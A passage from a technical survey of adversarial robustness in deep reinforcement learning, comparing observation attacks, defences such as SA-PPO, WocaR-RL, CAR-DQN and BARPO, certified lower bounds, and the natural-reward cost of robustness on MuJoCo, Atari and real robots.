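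CVaR is less sensitive than the minimum to one lucky attacker, but it depends on which attackers are in the grid. Adding a thousand useless attackers raises CVaR and leaves the minimum unchanged. The minimum is also a tighter upper bound on the true worst case, because an average over several attackers can't be lower than the result for the strongest attacker.

### How the ranking changed

The next table sets the lowest rewards from the tests of 2021 and 2022 beside those of 2026.

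| Defence | Hopper: earlier / 2026 | Walker2d: earlier / 2026 | HalfCheetah: earlier / 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 856 / 1,129 | 1,042 / 401 | 2,512 / 3,796 |
| ATLA | 1,232 / 869 | 1,224 / 222 | 2,576 / 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,529 / 615 | 2,248 / 1,624 | 3,840 / 1,934 |
| WocaR-RL | 2,390 / 596 | 2,722 / 185 | 4,269 / −89 |

In the earlier tests, the order was the same on all three robots, with WocaR-RL first, then PA-ATLA, ATLA and SA-PPO. In the 2026 tests, the order was reversed on Hopper. WocaR-RL came last of the four on all three robots, and SA-PPO, the oldest, came first on Hopper and HalfCheetah. RADIAL, another method from the years of the smoothness penalty, lost only 26 points to the strongest attack on HalfCheetah and beat all four there. Advis had the highest minimum score on every robot, in a comparison run by its inventors.

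Andam and colleagues retrained every agent on a newer version of the simulator, so the table does not show how the original agents would perform under stronger attacks. They trained ATLA for 2 million steps instead of 5 million, without a smoothness penalty, and removed the LSTM that ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL had previously used.

SA-PPO had already beaten the feedforward version of ATLA in 2021, so that part of the reversal is not new. But ATLA's new scores on Walker2d and HalfCheetah are far below its 2021 scores of 2,213 and 2,170. Shorter training, new code or more attackers could each explain the drop.

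The two groups also selected agents and averaged scores differently. Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 agents. Andam and colleagues searched for each method's most robust settings, trained three agents with them and reported the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarter of episodes. Discarding those episodes could matter a lot on Walker2d. SA-PPO's 401 points came with a standard deviation of 2,097, so some episodes must have gone well. If four fifths of episodes earned 300 points and one fifth earned 6,000, the plain average would be 1,440, but the interquartile mean would be 300. The standard deviation would be 2,280, close to the reported one.

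### An old attack does best

The 2026 results are also hard to reconcile with the accepted ranking of attacks. Across 18 cases (six defences on each of three robots), RS produced the lowest reward in ten, SA-RL in seven, and PA-AD in only one, even though PA-AD accounted for more than half of all the attackers.

In theory, PA-AD and SA-RL should beat RS because they plan ahead and it doesn't, but this advantage matters little if their training doesn't find the best attack. RS only requires fitting a critic to a fixed policy, which is easier than training a second agent, and Andam and colleagues tried 144 settings for it, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 30. On Walker2d, RS cut PA-ATLA's reward to 1,624, while the best SA-RL attacker left it at 4,701. Testing with only the two newer attacks, PA-AD and SA-RL, would have made that agent look more than twice as robust.

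The new PA-AD code may be wrong. The formula in the appendix selects the observation that changes the agent's action most, and it doesn't include the target action. An attacker that followed it would not use the target its director chose. The main text has the correct formula, so the appendix version may be a misprint.

Rankings can also depend on the perturbation budget. Under RS attacks on Hopper, Advis led SA-PPO by 640 points at a budget of 0.05, by 250 at the usual 0.075 and by 37 at 0.1. On Walker2d, Advis's score fell from 3,190 to 910 as the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.1. RADIAL's score barely changed over the same range, but it was only 543 at 0.05.

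### Shared code and shared errors

Most groups built on the previous group's code. WocaR-RL's program extends ATLA's, which extends SA-PPO's, and a single file contains several defences along with the tests. Andam and colleagues found that an error in the first program had carried over into the later ones. In the gradient search for the smoothness penalty, the code made the random noise much too small early in training, so the search hardly moved and the penalty had little effect.

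The SA-PPO agents in the 2021 tests used convex relaxation, so this problem didn't affect them. The full version of ATLA relied on the search, so correct code might have made it more robust. The error can't have disabled the penalty completely, since adding the penalty to ATLA raised the reward under attack on Ant by about 3,000 points. Andam and colleagues also found that RADIAL's code used a different training loss from the published one.

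Their library, advrl, has a separate file for each of six defences: SA-PPO, RADIAL, ATLA, PA-ATLA, WocaR-RL and Advis. It also includes the main attacks, from random noise to PA-AD. With each agent it stores the exact training command and the statistics used to normalise the observations. Those statistics matter because the budget applies to normalised readings. If one agent's joint angles varied twice as much as another's during training, the same $\epsilon$ allows twice the physical error. The library's code also differs from the original programs. Its version of ATLA, for example, raises the attack budget gradually, which the original did not do.

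*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) is a second library, which places a defence between the observation and the policy of an ordinary DQN, PPO or SAC agent. Its seven defences include a moving average over the last three observations, added noise, rounding to 4 bits and a detector that replaces suspicious readings. Its attacks are FGSM, ten steps of PGD, and a method that changes only the most influential readings.

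Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations on a moon-landing task and a motorway simulation. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop, while smoothing over time did consistently well. But the attacks all treat each step separately, and the library passes them the policy without the defence. A three-step moving average reduces errors that change sign. For example, readings off by $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ average to an error of $\epsilon/3$. An attacker who knew about the average could hold the error at $+\epsilon$ for three steps, and averaging would not reduce it. The results are therefore no evidence that smoothing stops an attacker who plans ahead.

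### Guarantees from below

Attacks can only give an upper bound on an agent's worst-case reward, and trying more of them can tighten that bound. Certificates give a lower bound. For SA-DQN on Pong and Freeway, the two bounds were equal because no perturbation of up to 1/255 could change any of the agent's actions in the test episodes.

A certification rate slightly below 100 percent gives a much weaker guarantee than a rate of 100 percent. SA-DQN's 98.4 percent on BankHeist leaves 16 of every 1,000 decisions uncertified. If an attacker changes one of them, the game may enter unchecked states, where the remaining certificates don't apply.

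*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several other certificates and adds one. The earliest it discusses, CARRL (2020), computes a lower bound on every action's value over the box around the observation and takes the action with the highest bound. The guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the value, so the agent's actual return could be lower if that estimate is wrong.

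The later methods use smoothing with random noise, which works for any network. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before it acts. If an attacker shifts the observation by $\delta$, the noisy observation comes from the same bell curve with its centre moved. The two curves overlap, and the total variation distance between them is

$$D_{TV} = 2\Phi\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

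where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the shift. The agent's action probabilities can't differ by more than this, whatever its network does with the noisy reading. The distance is 0.08 for a shift of $0.2\sigma$, 0.38 for a shift of $\sigma$ and 0.95 for a shift of $4\sigma$.

CROP (2022) applies the idea to single actions by averaging each action's value over the noise. If values run from 0 to 1 and the two highest averages are $q_1$ and $q_2$, the agent's choice can't change as long as the shift is shorter than

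$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right].$$

With averages of 0.7 and 0.5, $r$ is $0.26\sigma$. An attacker who moves all 28,224 of DQN's inputs by 1/255 causes a shift of length 0.66. Covering that attack would take noise with $\sigma = 2.5$, two and a half times the full range from black to white. SA-DQN's certificates cover the same attack without noise. CROP can also bound the reward of an episode, either statistically from many noisy episodes or by following every course of play that an attacker could bring about. The second method gives tighter bounds, but the computation it needs grows quickly.

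### Certifying the total reward

Policy smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, bounds the total reward directly. The attacker gets one budget for the whole episode,

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le \epsilon,$$

and may decide during play how to spend it. According to Li and colleagues, the proof shows that it is enough to consider an attacker who spends everything on one coordinate of the first observation. The problem then comes down to two bell curves a distance $\epsilon$ apart. If the noisy agent reaches a certain score in a share $p$ of undisturbed episodes, it reaches that score under attack in a share of at least

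$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $p = 0.99$, the guarantee is 0.91 at $\epsilon = \sigma$, 0.63 at $2\sigma$ and 0.05 at $4\sigma$. It applies to the agent acting on noisy observations, so it can never exceed what that agent earns without an attack. An agent trained on clean observations may play badly when noise is added. S-DQN and S-PPO, both from 2024, were designed for use with smoothing.

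Li and colleagues extended such guarantees to users who dislike risk. In place of the average return they bound the exponential utility,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

where $X$ is the return. At $\beta = -0.6$, an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 1.15 by this measure, compared with an average of 5. To find the bound, they consider every distribution of episodes within a certain divergence of normal play and calculate the worst. This set includes distributions that no attacker could produce, which makes the result pessimistic but leaves it valid. They estimate it from sampled episodes, so it holds with 99 percent confidence.

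Their derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They argue that an early error affects everything afterwards, but this doesn't prove that later errors add nothing. The result on policy smoothing could supply the missing proof for the Euclidean budget, because it shows that an attacker gains nothing by spreading the budget out.

In tests on moon landing, pole balancing and machine repair, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary ones. On the landing task, the bounds improved as $\beta$ fell from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$ but got worse at $-0.8$. The repair task suggests why. A cautious agent repairs the machine early, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change its decision, but an agent that is too cautious loses reward by making repairs it doesn't need.

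The advantage was largest at large budgets, where the guarantees are weakest. The noise on the landing task had $\sigma = 0.05$, and budgets ran up to 1. At a budget of only 0.2, the total variation distance is 0.95, so the bound falls towards the worst return the agent could get even without an attack. Risk-averse training raises the worst of these ordinary returns, which might account for part of the advantage. Li and colleagues compared certified bounds only with one another and ran no attacks, so the gap between the bounds and performance under attack on these tasks is unknown.

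For the robots, the usual attack budget is far larger than policy smoothing can usefully guarantee against. An attacker who moves each of Hopper's 11 readings by the usual 0.075 at every step of a 1,000-step episode causes a total shift of length 7.9. Suppose the agent adds noise with $\sigma = 1$, about as large as the normal variation of the readings, and reaches a given score in 99 percent of unattacked episodes. Policy smoothing then guarantees that score in roughly one attacked episode in 70 million.

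## What robustness costs when nobody attacks

A deployed agent may rarely or never meet an attacker, but if robustness training made it slower or clumsier, it loses reward in every episode. The table shows how far each defence's published natural reward is above or below that of plain PPO. The PPO figures come from Zhang and colleagues (2021).

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
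|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | +17% | 0% | −49% | −25% |
| ATLA, feedforward | −19% | −30% | −24% | −14% |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | +4% | −14% | −13% | −6% |
| PA-ATLA | +9% | −7% | −12% | −4% |
| WocaR-RL | +14% | −7% | −15% | −2% |

SA-PPO has the largest loss of natural reward in the table, from 7,117 to 3,632 on HalfCheetah, and its reward on Ant also fell, from 5,687 to 4,292. But SA-PPO's penalty raised the natural reward on Hopper, and in the 2020 tests it raised the natural reward on Humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624.

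Part of the drop in score in the last three rows comes from the LSTM. Without any defence, an LSTM agent scored only 2,785 on Walker2d and 5,609 on HalfCheetah. The full version of ATLA scored 38 and 10 percent higher than those agents.

### Why one penalty can both cost and earn reward

A smoother policy makes fewer jerky movements. That helps robots whose episodes end when they fall, such as Humanoid, Hopper and Walker2d, and SA-PPO kept or raised the natural reward on all three. Extra stability helps less on HalfCheetah, whose episodes run to full length however badly it stumbles, and on Ant, whose four legs make it hard to topple. HalfCheetah may also need sharp changes of force to run fast. The results fit this explanation, but five robots are too few to confirm it.

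The reward an agent loses when nobody attacks also depends on the designer's choices. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty's weight using only the reward under attack. HalfCheetah's perturbation budget was also twice Hopper's, so the penalty had to keep the policy's actions similar across a larger range of perturbed observations.

A later re-run suggests that the large losses were not inherent in the method. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained 17 agents per method and reported the median one. Their SA-PPO agent scored 4,780 on HalfCheetah, where plain PPO scored 5,048, and 5,367 on Ant, where plain PPO scored 5,381. However, their plain PPO agent scored about 2,000 points lower on HalfCheetah than the 2021 plain PPO agent, so the loss shrank partly because the baseline was weaker.

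### A case where the cost is real

In the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, the best policy without an attacker earns 100 from $S_1$. The memoryless policy with the highest worst-case return earns 60.7 from $S_1$ with or without an attacker, so using it gives up about 39 points when nobody attacks.

Because such a world may have no policy that is best in every state, later researchers mostly treated robustness and natural reward as competing aims. A group at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences disputed this in 2024. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argued that on most tasks of practical interest the ordinary optimum is already robust. (Haoran Li is the first author of this paper, of its 2025 extension and of the December 2025 study above.)

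Let $Q^*$ be the action values of the best policy without an attacker. They define a smaller perturbation set that contains only those observations for which the best action stays the same:

$$B^*(s) = \{\hat s \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\}.$$

The extended version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls a decision process with this restricted attacker an intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP).

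The main result is that the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy with one. The ordinary optimal policy takes the best action for whatever it observes, and by definition every allowed observation has the same best action as the true state. The attacker therefore can't change what the agent does, and the agent keeps its full natural value. No other policy can achieve a higher value under attack, because a policy combined with an attacker is another way of choosing actions in the true state, and none can beat the optimal policy.

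### How much the restriction assumes

The restriction rules out the counterexample by definition, because the damage in the three-state world comes from showing the agent $S_2$ when it is in $S_1$, and the best actions in those states differ. It also rules out a position reading that hides a bomb or a trap, for the same reason. The argument therefore depends on the claim that such states are rare.

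In 2024, Li and colleagues assumed that $B^*(s) = B(s)$ in every state, which is a very strong assumption if taken literally. Suppose a car can be anywhere between positions 0 and 10, and should steer left at 0 and right at 10. We can go from 0 to 10 in steps smaller than $\epsilon$, and by assumption no step changes the best action, so the best action would have to be the same at both ends. The assumption can hold only if one set of actions is best everywhere or if the states fall into groups more than $\epsilon$ apart. Game screens plausibly fall into such groups when the budget is one brightness step, but joint angles don't.

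The 2025 version drops this requirement and instead forbids the attacker from crossing a boundary where the best action changes. Li and colleagues call the difference from the ordinary SA-MDP negligible because the affected states take up a volume of about $\epsilon^d$ in a $d$-dimensional space. But the 2024 appendix proves this estimate only when action values are continuous and two actions tie for best in finitely many states. When action values are continuous, "left" and "right" tie at every point on the boundary between them, and in two or more dimensions that boundary is a line or surface with infinitely many points.

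Hopper's observations have 11 readings. In an 11-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a budget of 0.075 puts less than a billionth of the volume within reach of a single tied point, but 15 percent within reach of a flat boundary through the middle.

Volume is also a poor measure of risk, because an agent may spend most of its time near a boundary. An agent that balances a pole pushes left or right depending on which way the pole leans, and a well-balanced pole is always close to the point where the action changes. In defence of the claim, two actions that tie at the boundary have nearly equal values close to it, so one wrong choice there loses little return. If each wrong choice loses at most $g$, choosing wrongly at every step loses at most $g/(1-\gamma)$, or $100g$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. This defence fails where the values jump, as they may at the edge of a cliff, because a single mistake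 there can lose a lot of return.

The proofs also assume a finite set of actions. On a simulated robot, the best torque usually changes slightly with any change in the joint angles, so $B^*(s)$ may contain almost nothing except $s$. The theory is therefore most convincing for Atari at small perturbation budgets, where earlier evidence suggested that the network caused the problem, not the task.

### Training on the largest error

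DQN aims for the ordinary optimum, so if that optimum is robust, DQN's fragility needs an explanation. Li and colleagues argue that DQN makes its errors small on average, which allows large errors in a few places. Suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1 and an attacker can shift an observation by up to 0.05. A network that is wrong only in 20 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide, is right in 99.8 percent of states. Yet every state is within 0.05 of one of these intervals, so the attacker can always find a harmful observation. If training instead keeps the largest error small enough, only states near a true boundary remain vulnerable.

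They therefore want to minimise the largest violation of the Bellman equation, which they call the Bellman infinity-error, after the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the simulator moves on from the true state and gives no reward or next state for a false one. Their method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), compares the value at the worst observation in the box with the target from the true state:

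$$L = \sum_i w_i\, e_i, \qquad e_i = \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} \left|\, r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_i',a') - Q(\hat s,a_i) \right|.$$

The weights $w_i$ are proportional to $e^{e_i/\lambda}$, so samples with larger errors get more weight. With $\lambda = 1$ and two samples with errors of 3 and 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, only the sample with the largest error counts, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, all samples count equally.

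The table shows natural reward and reward under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 for several versions of the loss. The losses in the first two rows are ordinary Bellman errors, without a search for the worst observation.

| Loss | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 21 / −21 | 33.9 / 0 | 1,326 / 27 | 43,795 / 0 |
| Root mean square error | 21 / −21 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 1,315 / 19 | 30,620 / 0 |
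| CAR-DQN, equal weights | 20.6 / 20.7 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1,326 / 1,316 | 40,890 / 36,760 |
| CAR-DQN, $\lambda = 1$ | 21 / 21 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
| CAR-DQN, worst sample only | 21 / 21 | 31.6 / 31.5 | 1,308 / 1,289 | 25,160 / 24,540 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the agent lost almost none of its score when nobody attacked, and it scored higher on two games. On Road Runner, SA-DQN trained with gradient search scored 33,380 without an attack and 20,482 with one. Training took 14 hours for CAR-DQN, 27 for SA-DQN, 20 for WocaR-RL and 12 for RADIAL.

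The version with equal weights averages over samples and is still robust, so most of the benefit comes from searching the box around each observation, much as RADIAL does with its bounds. Li and colleagues instead read the results as proof that the infinity norm is necessary. The version that uses only the worst sample is closest to the theory, but it lost over 40 percent of the natural reward on Road Runner. They attribute this loss to wasted data, because each update uses only one sample from the batch.

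### Blaming the search instead of the goal

In the December 2025 study, Li and colleagues started from the ISA-MDP's conclusion that both aims share an optimum, and asked why training on robots doesn't reach it. They compared plain PPO with adversarially robust policy optimization (ARPO), a version that maximises reward under the strongest attacker. They report that ARPO cut the natural reward by 32 percent on Hopper, 56 percent on Walker2d, 72 percent on HalfCheetah and 68 percent on Ant.

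Their explanation is that worst-case training can get stuck at a stationary point, a policy that no small change would improve. Gradient methods such as PPO stop at these points, which may be far from the best policy. In a simple example, a single dial controls the policy, and its five settings earn rewards of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 without an attack but 10, 5, 5, 20 and 50 under the strongest one. The highest setting is best in both cases. Ordinary training climbs from the lowest setting to the highest. Worst-case training that starts at the lowest setting stays there because the policies in between are fragile, and the next one earns only 5 under attack.

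In an ISA-MDP with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a low-return point. Li and colleagues also proved that the robust policies can form two regions joined by a single policy, which a gradient method is unlikely to find.

Their remedy, BARPO (bilevel ARPO), trains against a different attacker, which shows the agent the observation that most changes its action probabilities. The MAD attack also maximises this change, and SA-PPO penalises it. Such an attacker often picks changes that do little harm, so the valleys are shallower. The full method adds the ordinary PPO objective, which they call guidance. The table gives natural reward and the lowest reward under six attacks.

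| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| WocaR-RL | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

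BARPO earned more reward than ARPO on every robot, both with and without an attack, so ARPO's robustness did not require its low natural reward. This part of the argument holds even if the ISA-MDP is a poor model of a robot. SA-PPO, which is five years older, also beat ARPO with and without an attack on every robot except Walker2d, so ARPO is an easy baseline to beat. The feedforward version of ATLA, whose attacker never fully catches up with the agent, also lost much less natural reward than ARPO in 2021, though with different code.

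A good part of the recovery comes from the ordinary PPO objective. When Li and colleagues added it to ARPO, the natural reward on HalfCheetah rose from 1,412 to 4,997, slightly above BARPO's. But BARPO's reward under attack was nearly three times as high, so the change of attacker matters too.

A trade-off also remains within BARPO. On Walker2d, adding guidance raised the natural reward from about 4,270 to 4,732 and lowered the attack reward from about 3,470 to 2,699. This could mean that the search still gets stuck, or that robustness on robot tasks does require giving up some natural reward. The experiments can't show which, because nobody knows the true optimum for these tasks.

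### Attacks that leave reward within reach

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the attacker according to how much reward the agent can still earn. In their example, an agent can cope with a badly distorted observation on open ground, but the same distortion makes it impossible to cross a narrow bridge. If the only route to the goal leads over the bridge, an agent trained against an attacker with a fixed perturbation budget may learn only to avoid it.

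They let the size of the perturbation vary from state to state. An attack $\xi$ is allowed only if the best policy for coping with it can still earn a share $\alpha$ of what the worst attack would take away:

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^*(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right].$$

If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, $\alpha = 0.6$ keeps at least 68 within reach.

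The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how much natural reward the agent should give up for safety. In the earlier example of two routes home, the route past the bomb was worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst attack, while the detour was worth 8 and 7. If the attacker takes as much as the rule allows, the detour is better when $\alpha$ is below 5/7, and the route past the bomb is better when $\alpha$ is above it.

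On large tasks these values are unknown, so a critic estimates the return for each possible size of perturbation. The attacker tries 40 sizes and finds the largest that leaves enough reward, then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit. The estimates use a delayed copy of the agent instead of the best possible policy.

Schott and colleagues tested observation attacks only on HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. They fine-tuned an agent that could already run. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained with a fixed perturbation size did well only near that size. Training with random sizes gave broader robustness, but the agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more reward at every size tested, and also with no perturbation. The tests used one-step gradient attacks similar to those in training. A learned attacker that plans ahead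 might undo much of the advantage.

### Switching policies during use

All these methods settle the trade-off before the agent goes into use. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, keep several policies and choose among them according to the rewards that come in. Their method, PROTECTED, aims for low regret over $T$ episodes, which here means the gap to the best single policy in hindsight:

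$$\text{Regret}(T) = \left(\max_{\pi} \sum_{t} J(\pi,\nu_t)\right) - \sum_{t} J(\pi_t,\nu_t).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy used in episode $t$, $\nu_t$ is the attacker in that episode and $J$ is the average return. If nobody attacks, an agent with low regret receives nearly the natural reward of the best available policy.

Liu and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can always achieve this when the comparison covers every possible policy, even if the attacker can show only one false observation in each state. They therefore train a small set of policies in advance and drop any policy that some mixture of the others matches or beats against every attacker. Suppose one policy earns 3,000 without an attack and 500 with one, and another earns 2,000 and 1,500. A third that earns 2,200 and 900 is redundant, because choosing between the first two by coin toss earns an average of 2,500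 without an attack and 1,000 with one.

At the start of each episode, the agent draws a policy at random, and policies that have earned more get a higher probability. For a set of $n$ policies and episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret relative to the best policy in the set is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{n \log n}{T}}.$$

With five policies, this bound falls to a tenth of the maximum return after about 3,200 episodes. It holds against any sequence of attackers, and the agent could adapt much faster to an attacker that never changes. On MuJoCo, Liu and colleagues reported higher rewards than earlier defences, both with and without attacks.

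The agent must be able to measure its true reward while in use, which an attacker may try to prevent. It also detects an attack only after losing reward to it. That may be acceptable for a program that plays thousands of short games, but not for a car, which might crash before it switches to its cautious policy.

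## Whether norm-bounded attacks matter for deployed systems

How much natural reward a defence should give up depends on how likely the assumed attack is. Nearly all the defences so far prepare the agent for an attacker who can alter every reading by up to $\epsilon$ at every time step. The case for this threat model rests partly on ordinary sensor errors and partly on real adversaries.

### Sensor errors and the worst case

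Designers can't predict every way a sensor will err. Readings can be noisy, a calibration error can shift them in one direction for hours, and a single fault can affect several sensors at once. An agent that withstands every sequence of perturbations within the norm bound also withstands these errors as long as they stay within it, and designers don't have to model them first.

Random noise is much less harmful than the worst case, though. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added noise to each of Hopper's readings, up to a set fraction of that reading's standard deviation in normal play. An ordinary PPO agent earned a reward of 2,658 without noise, 2,681 with noise of up to 0.1 and 2,299 with noise of up to 0.2. In the 2021 tests, a learned attacker with a budget of only 0.075 cut another PPO agent's reward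 on Hopper by 80 percent, while random noise of the same size cut it by 34 percent.

If noise is the only concern, a simpler defence may be enough. Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, penalises differences between the agent's actions at consecutive time steps and steadily increases the penalty's weight during training, without searching for harmful observations. Its Hopper agent scored 3,002 without noise. With noise of up to 0.5, it scored 1,743, compared with 1,343 for the ordinary agent. Training on Walker2d took about 20 percent longer than with plain PPO. Ahn and colleagues did not test CATS against adversarial attacks, so it may offer little protection against them.

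### What a budget means on a real sensor

On the simulated robots, the budget $\epsilon$ applies to normalised readings, so the same value can be too large for one sensor and too small for another. Suppose a knee's angle has a standard deviation of 20 degrees and its speed one of 200 degrees per second. A budget of 0.075 allows errors of 1.5 degrees and 15 degrees per second. The angle error may be far larger than any a good sensor makes, while the speed error may be smaller than the usual error of a rough speed estimate.

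The SA-MDP does not require a single budget. A designer could measure the largest error $\epsilon_i$ of each sensor and use

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : |\hat s_i - s_i| \le \epsilon_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

A single number makes papers easier to compare, but it doesn't tell an engineer whether an agent can cope with a particular robot's sensors.

The problem is clearest when the observations are not measurements. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) applied SA-PPO's penalty to four simulated robots that must reach their targets on an 8-by-8 grid without blocking one another. Each robot sees a 5-by-5 window of cells, in which zeros and ones mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of its target. Ahmed combined the penalty with training on attacked observations and a second penalty for changes under random noise, and kept the version of the network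 that did best under attack. A variant, MACER, also trains the robots to keep the same preferred action when Gaussian noise is added.

The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their targets. The PGD columns show the worst result from five random starts, and the last column shows the worst of 21 separate tests, which also included noise and missing data.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 0.2 | PGD, 0.3 | Worst of 21 tests |
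|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 72.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| With SA-PPO's penalty and attacks | 96.7 | 79.2 | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| With MACER as well | 95.0 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 77.5 |

Ahmed attributes the 2.5 percent to a single gradient step at a budget of 0.2. That is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 percent under PGD at the same budget, since PGD's ten steps from several starts should do at least as much damage. The 2.5 percent may come from one of the other tests. The PGD columns are better evidence about norm-bounded attacks, and they show a smaller but real improvement.

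A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker change an empty cell's entry from 0 to 0.2, a value no yes-or-no obstacle detector would report. Rounding every entry to 0 or 1 would remove any perturbation smaller than 0.5, so an undefended agent with rounded inputs would lose no performance at either PGD budget in the table. Ahmed's own example of a sensor error, an obstacle that isn't there, changes an entry by 1, which is well outside both budgets.

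### Smoother policies on real robots

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, base the size of the perturbation on the robot's own movement. If $s$ and $s'$ are consecutive states, their penalty compares the action in $s$ with the action at a random nearby point,

$$\tilde s_i = s_i + \xi_i\,(s'_i - s_i), \qquad -1 \le \xi_i \le 1.$$

A joint angle that changes by 2 degrees in one step gets a range of 2 degrees either way, and a reading that stays constant gets none. This range has a physical meaning, but it does not measure sensor error. The method samples one point from the range instead of searching for the worst one, then gives more weight to the samples where the actions differ most.

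Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained a walking policy in simulation and ran it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Over ten trials with a fixed series of speed commands, the penalty made the robot's movements smoother and reduced the energy used at its joints. The robot followed the commands about as accurately as it did when trained without the penalty. In a harder demonstration, with no pauses between commands and twice the sideways speed, the robot trained without the penalty fell, while the one trained with it stayed upright. This demonstration tested balance under genuine commands and involved no false observations.

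Smoothness also helped Ahn and colleagues move policies from a simulator to a Franka robot arm. The task was to hold the end of the arm within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. Plain PPO and CATS both succeeded every time in simulation. On the real arm, PPO swung back and forth and succeeded on only 8 percent of 36 targets, while CATS succeeded on 72 percent. On a second task, placing a cube, the difference was only one success in ten trials. A smoother policy can evidently help with differences between simulator and reality that nobody designed as an attack. However, neither group trained against worst-case observations, so the results don't show that an adversarial budget is the right way to get that smoothness.

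### Easier options for an attacker

Computing time is not much of an obstacle for a real adversary. FGSM needs only one gradient per frame, and Tekgul and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can prepare a fixed perturbation in advance and apply it regardless of what the agent observes. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) describes such perturbations as powerful and efficient.

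They object that most attacks within a norm ball require a real-time connection to the agent's observations. Someone with that connection could also freeze the camera image or replace it, as the SHIFT attack does, and might be able to send false commands directly to the motors. Keeping every change small makes sense mainly if a person or a program is checking the readings, and even then the changes may be detected, as Franzmeyer and colleagues found with SA-RL. Wang and Liu also cite work by Pan and colleagues that adapted attacks to physical robots, so the connection is not always necessary.

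Wang and Liu's own attacker only moves objects before the agent starts. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks, both controlled by one agent in this case, put onions in a pot and serve the soup. The attacker can make up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter, and every resulting kitchen could also arise in normal play. These changes alter the true state, so they are not observation perturbations, but a household robot would encounter similar changes every day.

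The table averages the published scores over six kitchen layouts. "Varied starts" means that training games began in the normal kitchen or in altered ones, some random and some chosen by the attack. BAT, Wang and Liu's method, first trains the agent to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the normal one, then continues with reinforcement learning from varied starts.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
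|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Even random changes lowered the ordinary agents' scores by almost 90 percent. RADIAL helped slightly, but agents trained with it scored a third lower than the ordinary agents in the normal kitchen. Wang and Liu had trained them to withstand perturbations of at most 1/255. If the input marks an onion with a 1, as such encodings usually do, one misplaced onion changes the input by 255 times that limit. Training with varied starts worked much better and barely lowered scores in the normal kitchen.

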